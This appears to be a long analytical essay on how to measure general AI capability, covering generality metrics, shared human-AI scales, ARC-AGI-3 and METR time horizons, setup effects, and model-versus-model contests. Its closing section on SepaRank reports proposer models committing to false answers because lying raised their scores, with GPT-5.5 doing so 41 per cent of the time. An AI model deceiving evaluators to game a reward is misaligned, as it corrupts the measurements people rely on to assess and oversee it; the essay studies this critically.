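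Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A program can check a proof or run some code, but judging a business plan takes time and people disagree about it, so benchmarks contain far more verifiable tasks. Models could still rank in the same order on both kinds of task, even if all of them were worse at open-ended work. But if the gap keeps growing, a score based on verifiable tasks will increasingly overstate progress on open-ended ones.

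*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variation in scores. After the researchers removed the variation that a measure of reasoning could predict, the factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the rest. If all the areas were equally related, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.78 between areas of creativity but only 0.45 between creativity and reasoning. The model that reasons best would then often not be the most creative. However, the true correlation between creativity and reasoning could be higher if the measure of reasoning was noisy.

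### Measuring generality separately from level

Dhar and colleagues adapted their measure of generality from a 2021 proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that separates generality from capability. By that measure, a perfectly general mind solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

To calculate generality, arrange the problems by difficulty and plot the mind's success rate at each level. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Let H be the average difficulty of the problems that the mind solves, counting each level of difficulty equally. For a perfectly general mind, H is exactly half of Ψ. The spread measures the departure from this ideal:

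spread = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ))

Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is infinite when the spread is zero. The table applies the formula to three invented minds and problems with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Mind | Success rate | Capability (Ψ) | Average difficulty solved (H) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 |
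| C | 100% up to difficulty 2, then 0% | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have the same capability. If the test has equally many problems at each level, both solve half of them, and the Rasch model gives them the same rating. But B might be a specialist that solves every mathematics problem and no language problem. Given a new problem of difficulty 3, we can be confident that A will solve it, while B's chance is only even unless we know the subject. C is much less capable than A but just as general. (The original formula therefore avoids the flaw noted earlier in Dhar and colleagues' version.)

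The measure has weaknesses too. B's curve would look the same if B had no speciality and succeeded half the time on every problem, so a large spread could mean either specialisation or unreliability. The result also depends on who decides what is difficult. The pocket calculator discussed earlier would look erratic if problems were ranked by how difficult they are for humans.

Dhar and colleagues think generality should replace intelligence as the target of AI evaluation. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that we want systems able to do many things, that a fixed set of tasks can represent this ability, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only the first assumption.

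In their illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but no single quality can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports. The third aims for good average performance across all three and succeeds. But this engineer included polo from the start, so the example doesn't show how the robot would do at a sport it wasn't built for, such as tennis.

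Even if evaluators don't need to settle what intelligence is, forecasters need some reason to think that success on tested tasks will carry over to others. Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem that testing on n tasks instead of one tightens the limit on error by a factor of about √n. The theorem applies to further tasks drawn from the same distribution, and a new kind of task may not come from that distribution.

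### Can a score predict kinds of task left out of the fit?

To justify a single general score, researchers should show that it predicts results on kinds of tasks that weren't used to fit it. For example, they could fit a score without any robotics tasks and then see whether models with higher scores control robots better. The score would also have to predict results better than release date or size alone, since newer and larger models do better at most things. And it would have to predict results among models of similar strength.

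Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, but each of those benchmarks helped determine the index. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes what the ECI measures as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks. Only results from outside the index can show whether that propensity extends to other tasks.

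Several methods predict unmeasured scores, but most of them fill gaps in a table of familiar tests. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) hides the scores of one group of models at a time, reveals up to 15 per model, and predicts the rest, all on tests that other models have already taken. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* can't reliably predict scores for models with unusual profiles and has not been tested on speech or robotics. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) adds that methods of this type use only overall scores, not the answers to individual questions.

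Kearns left out each of the 19 types of reasoning problem in turn and used the other 18 to estimate five abilities for each model. Kearns then used the weakest 80 per cent of scores on the missing type to learn how much each ability mattered for it, and predicted the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a method based on that of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for model size alone. One type that was unusually hard to predict accounts for much of these averages, but without it the errors are still about 0.89, 0.99 and 2.35. Both methods based on test results therefore predicted far better than size, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

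This result supports prediction from one reasoning problem to another within a single benchmark. It does not test whether a single score could make such predictions, because each prediction used five abilities and some results from the held-out problem type.

Ruan and colleagues used simple tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming to predict how well models would carry out tasks over many steps as agents. Using agent results only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. This is good evidence that ability can carry over to a substantially different kind of task. But they used several dimensions of ability, with programming the most important, and needed the weaker models' agent results to learn how these dimensions relate to agent performance.

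A stricter test would check whether the general score ranks models correctly on a new kind of task without using any results from that kind of task. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training, and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for them. Solving this problem would require developers to disclose their training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice, but researchers could avoid this by choosing the tasks before any model attempts them.

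## Can people and AI systems share one scale?

To be rated on one scale, people and AI systems must attempt some of the same problems. Two solvers with the same ability must also have the same chance of solving each problem, whatever group they belong to. Psychologists call this second requirement measurement invariance. A word problem about cricket violates it, because Indian pupils will probably do better on it than Finnish pupils who are just as good at mathematics.

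In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success are θ − b, where θ is the solver's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. Invariance means that each problem has the same b for people and AI systems. If every problem were harder for AI systems by the same amount, the calculation would give AI systems lower abilities. The differences in difficulty between problems therefore have to match across the two groups, which requires both groups to find the problems hard in the same order.

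Suppose people solve problem P 90 per cent of the time and problem Q 50 per cent of the time, while an AI system solves P 50 per cent of the time and Q 90 per cent. Comparing them on P alone puts the AI system 382 Elo points below people, and comparing them on Q alone puts it 382 points above. Using both problems produces a tie, which wrongly predicts that people and the AI system are equally likely to solve each problem. Collecting more results will not correct this error.

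Such reversals are common. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but none for storing new long-term memories, which most people do every day without trying. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes a 2024 study in which people attempted 400 of the original puzzles. A puzzle's difficulty for people did not correlate with its difficulty for AI systems.

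On some kinds of problem, the order of difficulty is the same for people and AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) cites earlier work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where the same measures of difficulty predict the errors of both people and language models. A common scale may therefore work for one kind of problem but fail when it combines several.

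### A test that put people level with a simple program

Even if people and AI systems find the same problems harder, that is not enough to put them on one scale. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) based a practical test on Legg and Hutter's idea of giving simpler environments more weight. The solver moves around a network of three to nine cells with two characters, Good and Evil, which move in repeating patterns and leave rewards and penalties. The solver has to work out which character is which and stay close to Good.

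Twenty people from a university department each took seven exercises, with 350 moves in total. Q-learning, a standard program that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation, took them too. Random moves would average a reward of 0, and the highest possible reward is 1. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The published statistics imply that Q-learning's true average was between about 0.05 below people's and 0.09 above it, so people can't have been much better at this test.

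People and the Q-learning program both did worse when the patterns were more complex, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for the program. The test therefore passed a rough check that difficulty increases in the same direction for both. The program had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its settings on similar environments.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was not general enough. They mainly blamed the weighting, which favours very simple patterns and excludes rich interaction. They wanted more environments in which solvers build up knowledge, interact with others and get a response to their actions. They also warned that a test can work for people and machines separately but be useless for placing both on one scale.

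The tie between the 20 people and Q-learning is probably a fair result for spotting short repeating patterns, but that skill isn't general intelligence. The same people could do many other things that Q-learning can't, which is strong independent evidence that they are more able. That evidence matters because rejecting a test only for contradicting our existing beliefs would be somewhat circular, and a scale that could only confirm those beliefs would be pointless.

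### What ARC-AGI-3 compared

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), around things that people find easy. The solver plays unfamiliar games on a coloured grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by pressing keys and clicking on cells. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, which limits the value of stored knowledge.

At the launch in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve 100 per cent of the games and that leading AI models scored below 1 per cent. These figures measure different things. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The 100 per cent is therefore partly a result of selection, and it describes people as a group. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of finishing a game, there is an 89 per cent chance that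 at least one person in a group of ten will finish it.

An AI model's score depends on how many actions it uses. On each level that it completes, it gets

score = (h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number used by the median person among those who completed the level. (There is a cap to limit the credit for beating people.) A model that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25 per cent. Later levels count more than early ones. A person who finished everything with 40 per cent more actions than the median would score only 51 per cent.

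The models really were far behind, however. A run ends when the model has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level right at that limit would score about 4 per cent. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. The order of difficulty for AI systems can evidently change within months. In March, linking people and AI models through these games would have placed the models far below people, while many benchmarks of academic knowledge would have placed them above. An evaluator would have to recheck measurement invariance for each new generation of models.

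### Using human working time as the ruler

One way to anchor a shared scale is to measure a problem's difficulty by how long people need to solve it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task, t, is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve for each agent:

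log-odds of success = a(log h − log t)

Here h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter model with difficulty measured by human time. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and solves 80 per cent of 30-minute tasks, the curve predicts that it will solve 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

The unit doesn't depend on other AI systems, so it stays the same as they improve. Whether the horizon rises in step with ability is a separate question. A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

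The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If that time measured difficulty as well for GPT-5 as it does for people, its chances of success on these tasks would have been fairly similar.

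The mismatch between kinds of work is much larger. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. An agent with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two to six minutes when using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

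Horizons also depend on which people are timed. Top engineers, or staff who already knew the project, would be faster than METR's professionals, so the tasks would count as shorter and every horizon would fall. Using the ordinary average of the times instead of the geometric mean would make the tasks count as about 25 per cent longer.

People also fail at long tasks, so the task length at which an AI agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time doesn't show how it compares with a person. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* recommends comparing an agent with the human success rate at each task length, and estimates on that basis that AI would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. But without such rates, time horizons can be used to compare AI systems with each other but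 not with people.

METR is also running out of hard tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January 2026 METR acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In March it found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

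### Rarity in the world's population

Romero and colleagues measure difficulty by how few people could solve a problem. If a share p of the world's population would succeed, the problem's level is

level = −log p

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that one person in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. A problem that only one living person could solve would be at about level 9.9. Separate scales cover 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge, such as attention, comprehension and quantitative reasoning.

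The human results come from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the ICAR reasoning tests, a reasoning test from UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions for checking language models. None of these used a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers gave a language model each question, the success rate in the original sample and a description of the people in it. They asked the model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

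They checked this method by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to estimate the success rate in the whole sample. On ICAR, the five models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for reusing the subgroup's rate. On TIMSS, the more varied test, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates there correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the subgroup's own rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ordering of the questions less accurate.

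Generalizing from a subgroup to a sample that includes it is also easier than generalizing from a sample to all of humanity. Checking the second step requires testing a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues themselves warn that language models have Western biases and that errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance.

They also tested whether a step means the same on each scale. A language model had used written rules to rate every question from 0 to 5 on each dimension, and each step up was supposed to make success ten times rarer. It actually made success about 32 times rarer for the volume of material in a task, 17 times rarer for attention and 5 times rarer for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, it made almost no difference. So a 4 on one scale was not comparable with a 4 on another until someone recalibrated the scales. The top levels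 are especially uncertain because most of the questions were easy.

Rarity can also reflect experience more than ability. Only about one person in 100,000 speaks Faroese, so understanding a Faroese nursery rhyme would be a level-5 achievement, even though small children in the Faroe Islands can do it. A language model trained on Faroese text would get the same credit.

### Counting the people who can match a result

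An evaluator could avoid the extrapolation by giving the same problem to many people and counting how many match the AI system, but this could require a very large sample. If nobody in a sample of n people succeeds, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true share who could is below about 3/n. If none of the 486 people who took part in the tests for ARC-AGI-3 matched a result, we could conclude with that confidence that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of similar people could match it. Showing that fewer than one in a million could do so would take about three million people.

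Contests reduce the number because strong solvers choose to enter them. But contestants have also trained, so counting them doesn't show how many other people could match the result after the same training.

Any count of the people an AI system outperforms also has to include those who fail the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, but that baseline leaves out people who didn't complete the level. If five people out of ten complete a level, an AI model that beats the median finisher has outperformed at least eight of the ten, including the five who didn't finish.

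### Matching a battery of human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt human tests for ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
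|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This approach puts people and AI systems on one scale by including only abilities that educated people have. Performance above the level of an educated adult earns no extra points, so the scale can measure how far an AI system falls short of that level but not how far it exceeds people in other areas.

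The total also lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. A surgeon who could no longer form new memories would lose only 10 points, but could hardly go on working. For many jobs, the lowest score in the table is more informative than the total.

The ten categories come from studies of how people differ from one another, and AI systems may differ from people in other ways. Nearly every adult can form long-term memories, so designers of human test batteries have little reason to give that ability much weight. It accounted for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed.

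### Profiles instead of a single number

If people and AI systems find problems hard in different orders, an evaluator can use several scales instead of one. ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, takes this approach, and Romero and colleagues took their 18 dimensions from it. A language model reads each problem and rates how much of each ability the problem demands, without seeing anyone's answers. An AI system's ability on a dimension is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

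Suppose one question needs knowledge at level 4 and reasoning at level 1, and another needs knowledge at level 1 and reasoning at level 4. A person with knowledge at level 2 and reasoning at level 5 will usually solve only the second. An AI system with knowledge at level 5 and reasoning at level 3 will usually solve only the first. These results contradict each other on a single scale, because each solver finds a different question harder, but they are consistent if knowledge and reasoning have separate scales.

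A good profile should predict results on new problems. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks and found that demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the question's text. The advantage was largest on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the accuracy at about 88 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80 per cent of the time, so the 88 per cent figure needs to be compared with each model's success rate.

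Each dimension must still measure the same ability in the same way for people and AI systems, a condition called measurement invariance. The results for people don't show that the comprehension scale does this, because they found questions with higher ratings hardly any harder. Without weights for the 18 dimensions, profiles can rank two minds only when one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one.

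### A rating belongs to a mind with a budget

People and AI systems rarely work under the same conditions. An AI model may be able to make a thousand attempts overnight, and a person may have a colleague to ask. The time, tools, attempts, money and help available to a solver affect its results, so the definition of a competitor has to include them.

An AI model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", software designed for a particular company's models that also keeps their private reasoning between moves. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting.

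The setup can also reverse a ranking. The table combines Faisal's figures with ARC Prize's list of results. The list doesn't include the setup behind Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but that setup must differ from the standard one.

| AI model | Standard setup (%) | With adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

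Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Fable 5.2 a standard score of 79 per cent, which doesn't change the order.)

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 7.8 per cent on the official setup, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 when it could keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize argued that a uniform setup was the fair way to compare companies, and OpenAI pointed out that commercial developers adapt such software to each model. Both arguments are reasonable, but the adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

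Help designed for particular games may not carry over to others. Software built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game, but in another, which the software's designers had not seen, the model scored 0 with or without it. Preparation can also produce high scores on cheap hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a purpose-built agent that scored 75.56 per cent on a contest version of ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card. That contest used different games, and part of the credit belongs to the people who designed the agent.

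GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester but cost much more, so ranking them by cost reverses the order. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. That is roughly $20 per solved game if every tester succeeds, or about $80 if only two in ten do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows this kind of trade-off among AI models by plotting scores against cost.

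More time can reverse a ranking too. In METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), human experts and AI agents worked on the same machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as the people when both had two hours per problem, but the people scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now two years old, but the ranking of any two minds could reverse this way if one gains more from extra time than the other.

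Extra attempts can also change which mind ranks higher. Suppose mind A always solves the same half of a set of problems, while mind B has a 20 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, A solves 50 per cent and B solves 20 per cent. With ten attempts, A still solves 50 per cent but B solves 89 per cent, as long as something can recognise a correct answer. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of about two hours suggest a mixture of these two patterns. It sometimes succeeded on a third of the tasks, where repeated attempts could help, and always failed on another third, where they probably wouldn't.

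An evaluator can account for differences in time, tools and help by entering the same mind several times with different resources. An adult with 20 minutes and no notes would be one competitor, and the same adult with a week, a computer and three colleagues would be another. Each would have its own rating, and the differences would show how much the extra resources helped.

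## How can minds be ranked when they outperform the people who write the tests?

Examiners have to write questions, tell right answers from wrong ones, and estimate how difficult each question is. All three tasks get harder when the test-takers are better than the examiners. A professor may be unable to think of a question that the best AI system can't answer, or to tell whether its answer is right. Difficulty is also hard to estimate, because item response theory gives no finite difficulty to a problem that nobody has solved.

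Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 takes longer. A weak examiner can therefore test a strong mind, provided the examiner has a source of questions.

### Duels between problem-setters

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged his fellow mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a problem-solving contest. Each left thirty problems for the other with a notary, and whoever solved more within fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty, and Fior solved none. The contest didn't need an examiner better than the contestants, because they wrote the problems for each other.

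*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) revived this format for AI models. Nineteen models each wrote 30 mathematics problems, and every other model tried to solve them. To write a problem, a model first wrote itself instructions for making one hard, then wrote the problem, then tried to make it harder. When the four models best at writing problems used this full procedure, the solvers got 25 per cent wrong, compared with 5 per cent when the same four wrote problems in a single step.

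The tournament produced 559 usable problems and 10,062 attempts. A Rasch fit gave each model a rating as a solver and each problem a difficulty. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote, and its overall rating is the mean of its solver and author ratings.

| AI model | Solver rating | Author rating | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
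| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low effort) | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems. The overall ranking gives the two skills equal weight. GPT-5.4 would lead if solving counted for more than about 74 per cent, and the margins of error overlap anyway. A model can be much better at one skill than the other. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was the worst solver of the 19 but the eighth-best author.

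A contest like this should get harder as its contestants improve, and there is some evidence that it does. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 27.6 per cent were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0 per cent of the problems written by the other models. But 39 per cent of all the problems were too easy to help rank the models, because every model solved them except the author, which didn't attempt its own.

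MathDuels still needs a judge. When a solver's answer differs from the problem author's, GPT-5.4, which is also a contestant, decides whether the problem makes sense and which submitted answer is right. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rejudge 414 problems. The two judges agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5 per cent of the time and chose different answers to only two problems, with each judge wrong once. This is reassuring as long as the judge is about as good as the best contestant, but a much better mathematician could give a correct answer that GPT-5.4 rejects. And if every solver makes the same mistake as the author, nobody checks the problem.

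*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) replaces the judge with a computer program. Each puzzle is a short piece of Python code that accepts or rejects an input, and the solver has to find an input the code accepts. Running the code shows whether an answer is correct, however capable the solver is. One puzzle, written by Claude Opus 4.8, required a number between 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁰ that is both a perfect square and a triangular number (one in the series 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), and GPT-5.4 found one. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had earlier built a similar contest called SKATE, in which language models set each other checkable tasks.

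In The Token Games, two models take turns writing puzzles for each other over 14 rounds. The proposer must also supply a solution to its own puzzle. If that solution fails, the solver gets a point. If it works and the solver fails, the proposer gets the point, and if both succeed, the round is a draw. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the duel results into ratings. Eighteen models played 918 duels, for about $2,350 in total. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with five established benchmarks, and three separate tournament runs ranked the models in almost the same order.

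Setting a good puzzle was much harder than solving one. Proposers won only 16 per cent of rounds. In 28 per cent their own solution was wrong, and in the other 56 per cent the opponent solved the puzzle. GPT-5.4 finished 301 points above GPT-5.5, which implies that it would win 85 per cent of duels between them. The two models solved 98.9 and 97.6 per cent of valid puzzles respectively, but won 60.4 and 38.2 per cent of their rounds as proposers, so nearly all of the gap comes from setting puzzles. GPT-5.5 has the higher score on four of the five benchmarks, though.

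### Questions that only the proposer can answer

The rules of these duels exclude questions such as "What number am I thinking of?" because a proposer could win every round with such questions, regardless of its ability. Requiring the proposer to write the number down in advance would stop it from changing its answer, but the solver would still be guessing.

Requiring a checkable answer doesn't solve the problem either. A proposer can multiply two 300-digit primes and ask for the factors. Anyone with a computer can check the answer instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. The proposer knows them only because it started from them. A mediocre mind could beat a brilliant one with this trick, and if both used it, the proposer would win every round and the duel would end in a draw.

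Something similar happened in The Token Games, where Grok 4.20 failed to solve a six-line puzzle from GPT-5.4 that required factoring a large number. The intended factor was the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were the two top-rated models. Hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, featured in 48 per cent of GPT-5.4's puzzles, and cryptography featured in 51 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

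Henniger and Poesia tested whether the models could solve their own puzzles without their notes. GPT-5.4 had set 431 valid puzzles that its opponents failed, and it couldn't solve 99 of them. Henniger and Poesia take the puzzles that nobody solved as a sign of real difficulty, and some may be. But a proposer that can't solve its own puzzle from scratch has shown only that it started from the answer. Counting a win only when the proposer can also solve the puzzle without its notes would remove many of these cases, though it would double the work.

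A milder problem is that a solver may already remember the answer. GPT-5.5 set a puzzle whose solution was a number from the first block of Bitcoin transactions. A solver could find the number by trying about four billion possibilities, but Claude Opus 4.7 recalled it from memory.

The larger limitation is the restriction to mathematics and code. In a contest between business plans, a judge who is worse at planning than the contestants may pick the wrong winner.

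### SepaRank: rewarding questions that divide the solvers

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest called SepaRank that needs no judge. A proposer asks a group of solvers a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Each solver reports the probability that the committed answer is yes. The proposer scores higher when the reports are further apart, and solvers score higher when their reports are closer to the committed answer.

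According to arxiviq, a newsletter that summarises research papers, the proposer's reward is four times the variance of the solvers' reports. Suppose the proposer commits to yes and five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The variance is 0.154, so the proposer earns 0.61. A solver's loss is the squared distance between its report and the answer, with yes counting as 1, so the three solvers at 0.9 lose 0.01 each and the other two lose 0.81 each. A solver that always reports 0.5 loses 0.25 every time.

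This removes the reward for asking about secret numbers. If the question is whether the proposer is thinking of an odd number, a sensible solver reports 0.5. When all solvers do so, the spread is zero and the proposer earns nothing. The same goes for asking whether the smaller factor of an enormous number ends in a 3.

The protection works only if solvers report low confidence when they are unlikely to know the answer. GPT-4o mini confidently favoured the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than if it had always reported 0.5. Solvers like that can produce a spread even on an unanswerable question. Proposers could also get easy rewards by separating the weakest models from the rest, so SepaRank gradually picks the more successful models as solvers more often.

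Bundling questions is another way to increase the spread. Suppose one solver is 99 per cent sure of each of 20 unrelated statements and another is 90 per cent sure. If asked how likely it is that all 20 are true, the first should report 82 per cent and the second 12 per cent. Han and colleagues think this may be a fair way to make a question harder, since solving a long problem also requires getting many steps right.

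Eleven models played ten games of 20 rounds each in each of two versions of the contest. In one, the proposer wrote a short program and committed to whether it returned 0 or 1. In the other, the proposer asked a question in ordinary language. Every model proposed once a round to a group of five others, and its score for the round combined its results as proposer and as solver.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. Across the 11 models, SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with average benchmark scores. This is impressive for a method that uses no human-written questions and no answer key, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 0.8. The models also range from an old, small one to some of the best of mid-2026, and almost any two tests would agree across such a wide range of ability.

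The scores have wide margins of error. In the program version, arxiviq reports scores of 12.9 ± 1.5 for GPT-5.5, 9.7 ± 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 ± 2.8 for third-placed Qwen 3.7 Max. In the ordinary-language version, the top two models were statistically indistinguishable.

### What does SepaRank measure if lying pays?

In the program version, 87 per cent of proposers' commitments matched what the program returned. The false commitments earned 2.4 times as much as the accurate ones.

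A proposer can gain by lying because solvers have to predict the answer it commits to, which need not be true. Suppose a program obviously returns 1. A solver that trusts the proposer reports a probability near 1, while one that suspects a lie reports something much lower. Their disagreement rewards the proposer even though the program is easy. GPT-5.5, the highest scorer, was also the least honest. arxiviq reports that it committed to a false answer 41 per cent of the time, and it sometimes used the same template with a true answer in one round and a false one in another.

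The figure of 2.4 probably overstates how much a model gains by lying deliberately. Some false commitments must be honest mistakes about complicated programs, and complicated programs would divide the solvers anyway. GPT-5.5 may also be better than other models at writing programs that divide the solvers, whether or not it lies about them.

Claude Opus 4.8 lost ground because it did the opposite. Its commitments were accurate 97.5 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent of its programs contained explanatory comments, which helped the solvers to agree. It ranked third as a solver in the program version but fifth overall, according to arxiviq. SepaRank would also give a lower score to a person who explains things clearly, even though that doesn't make them a worse problem-solver.

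The ordinary-language version has the same difficulty in other forms. One question asked solvers whether their own player name was on a list of five, which can divide a group without being hard for anyone. Some solvers studied the proposer instead of the question. Kimi K2.7 noticed that one proposer always committed to yes as the answer to questions about the current year, whichever year it named, and answered accordingly. Models also copied each other's questions, and according to arxiviq, the share of duplicates rose from 3 per cent in the first five rounds to 20 per cent in the last five.

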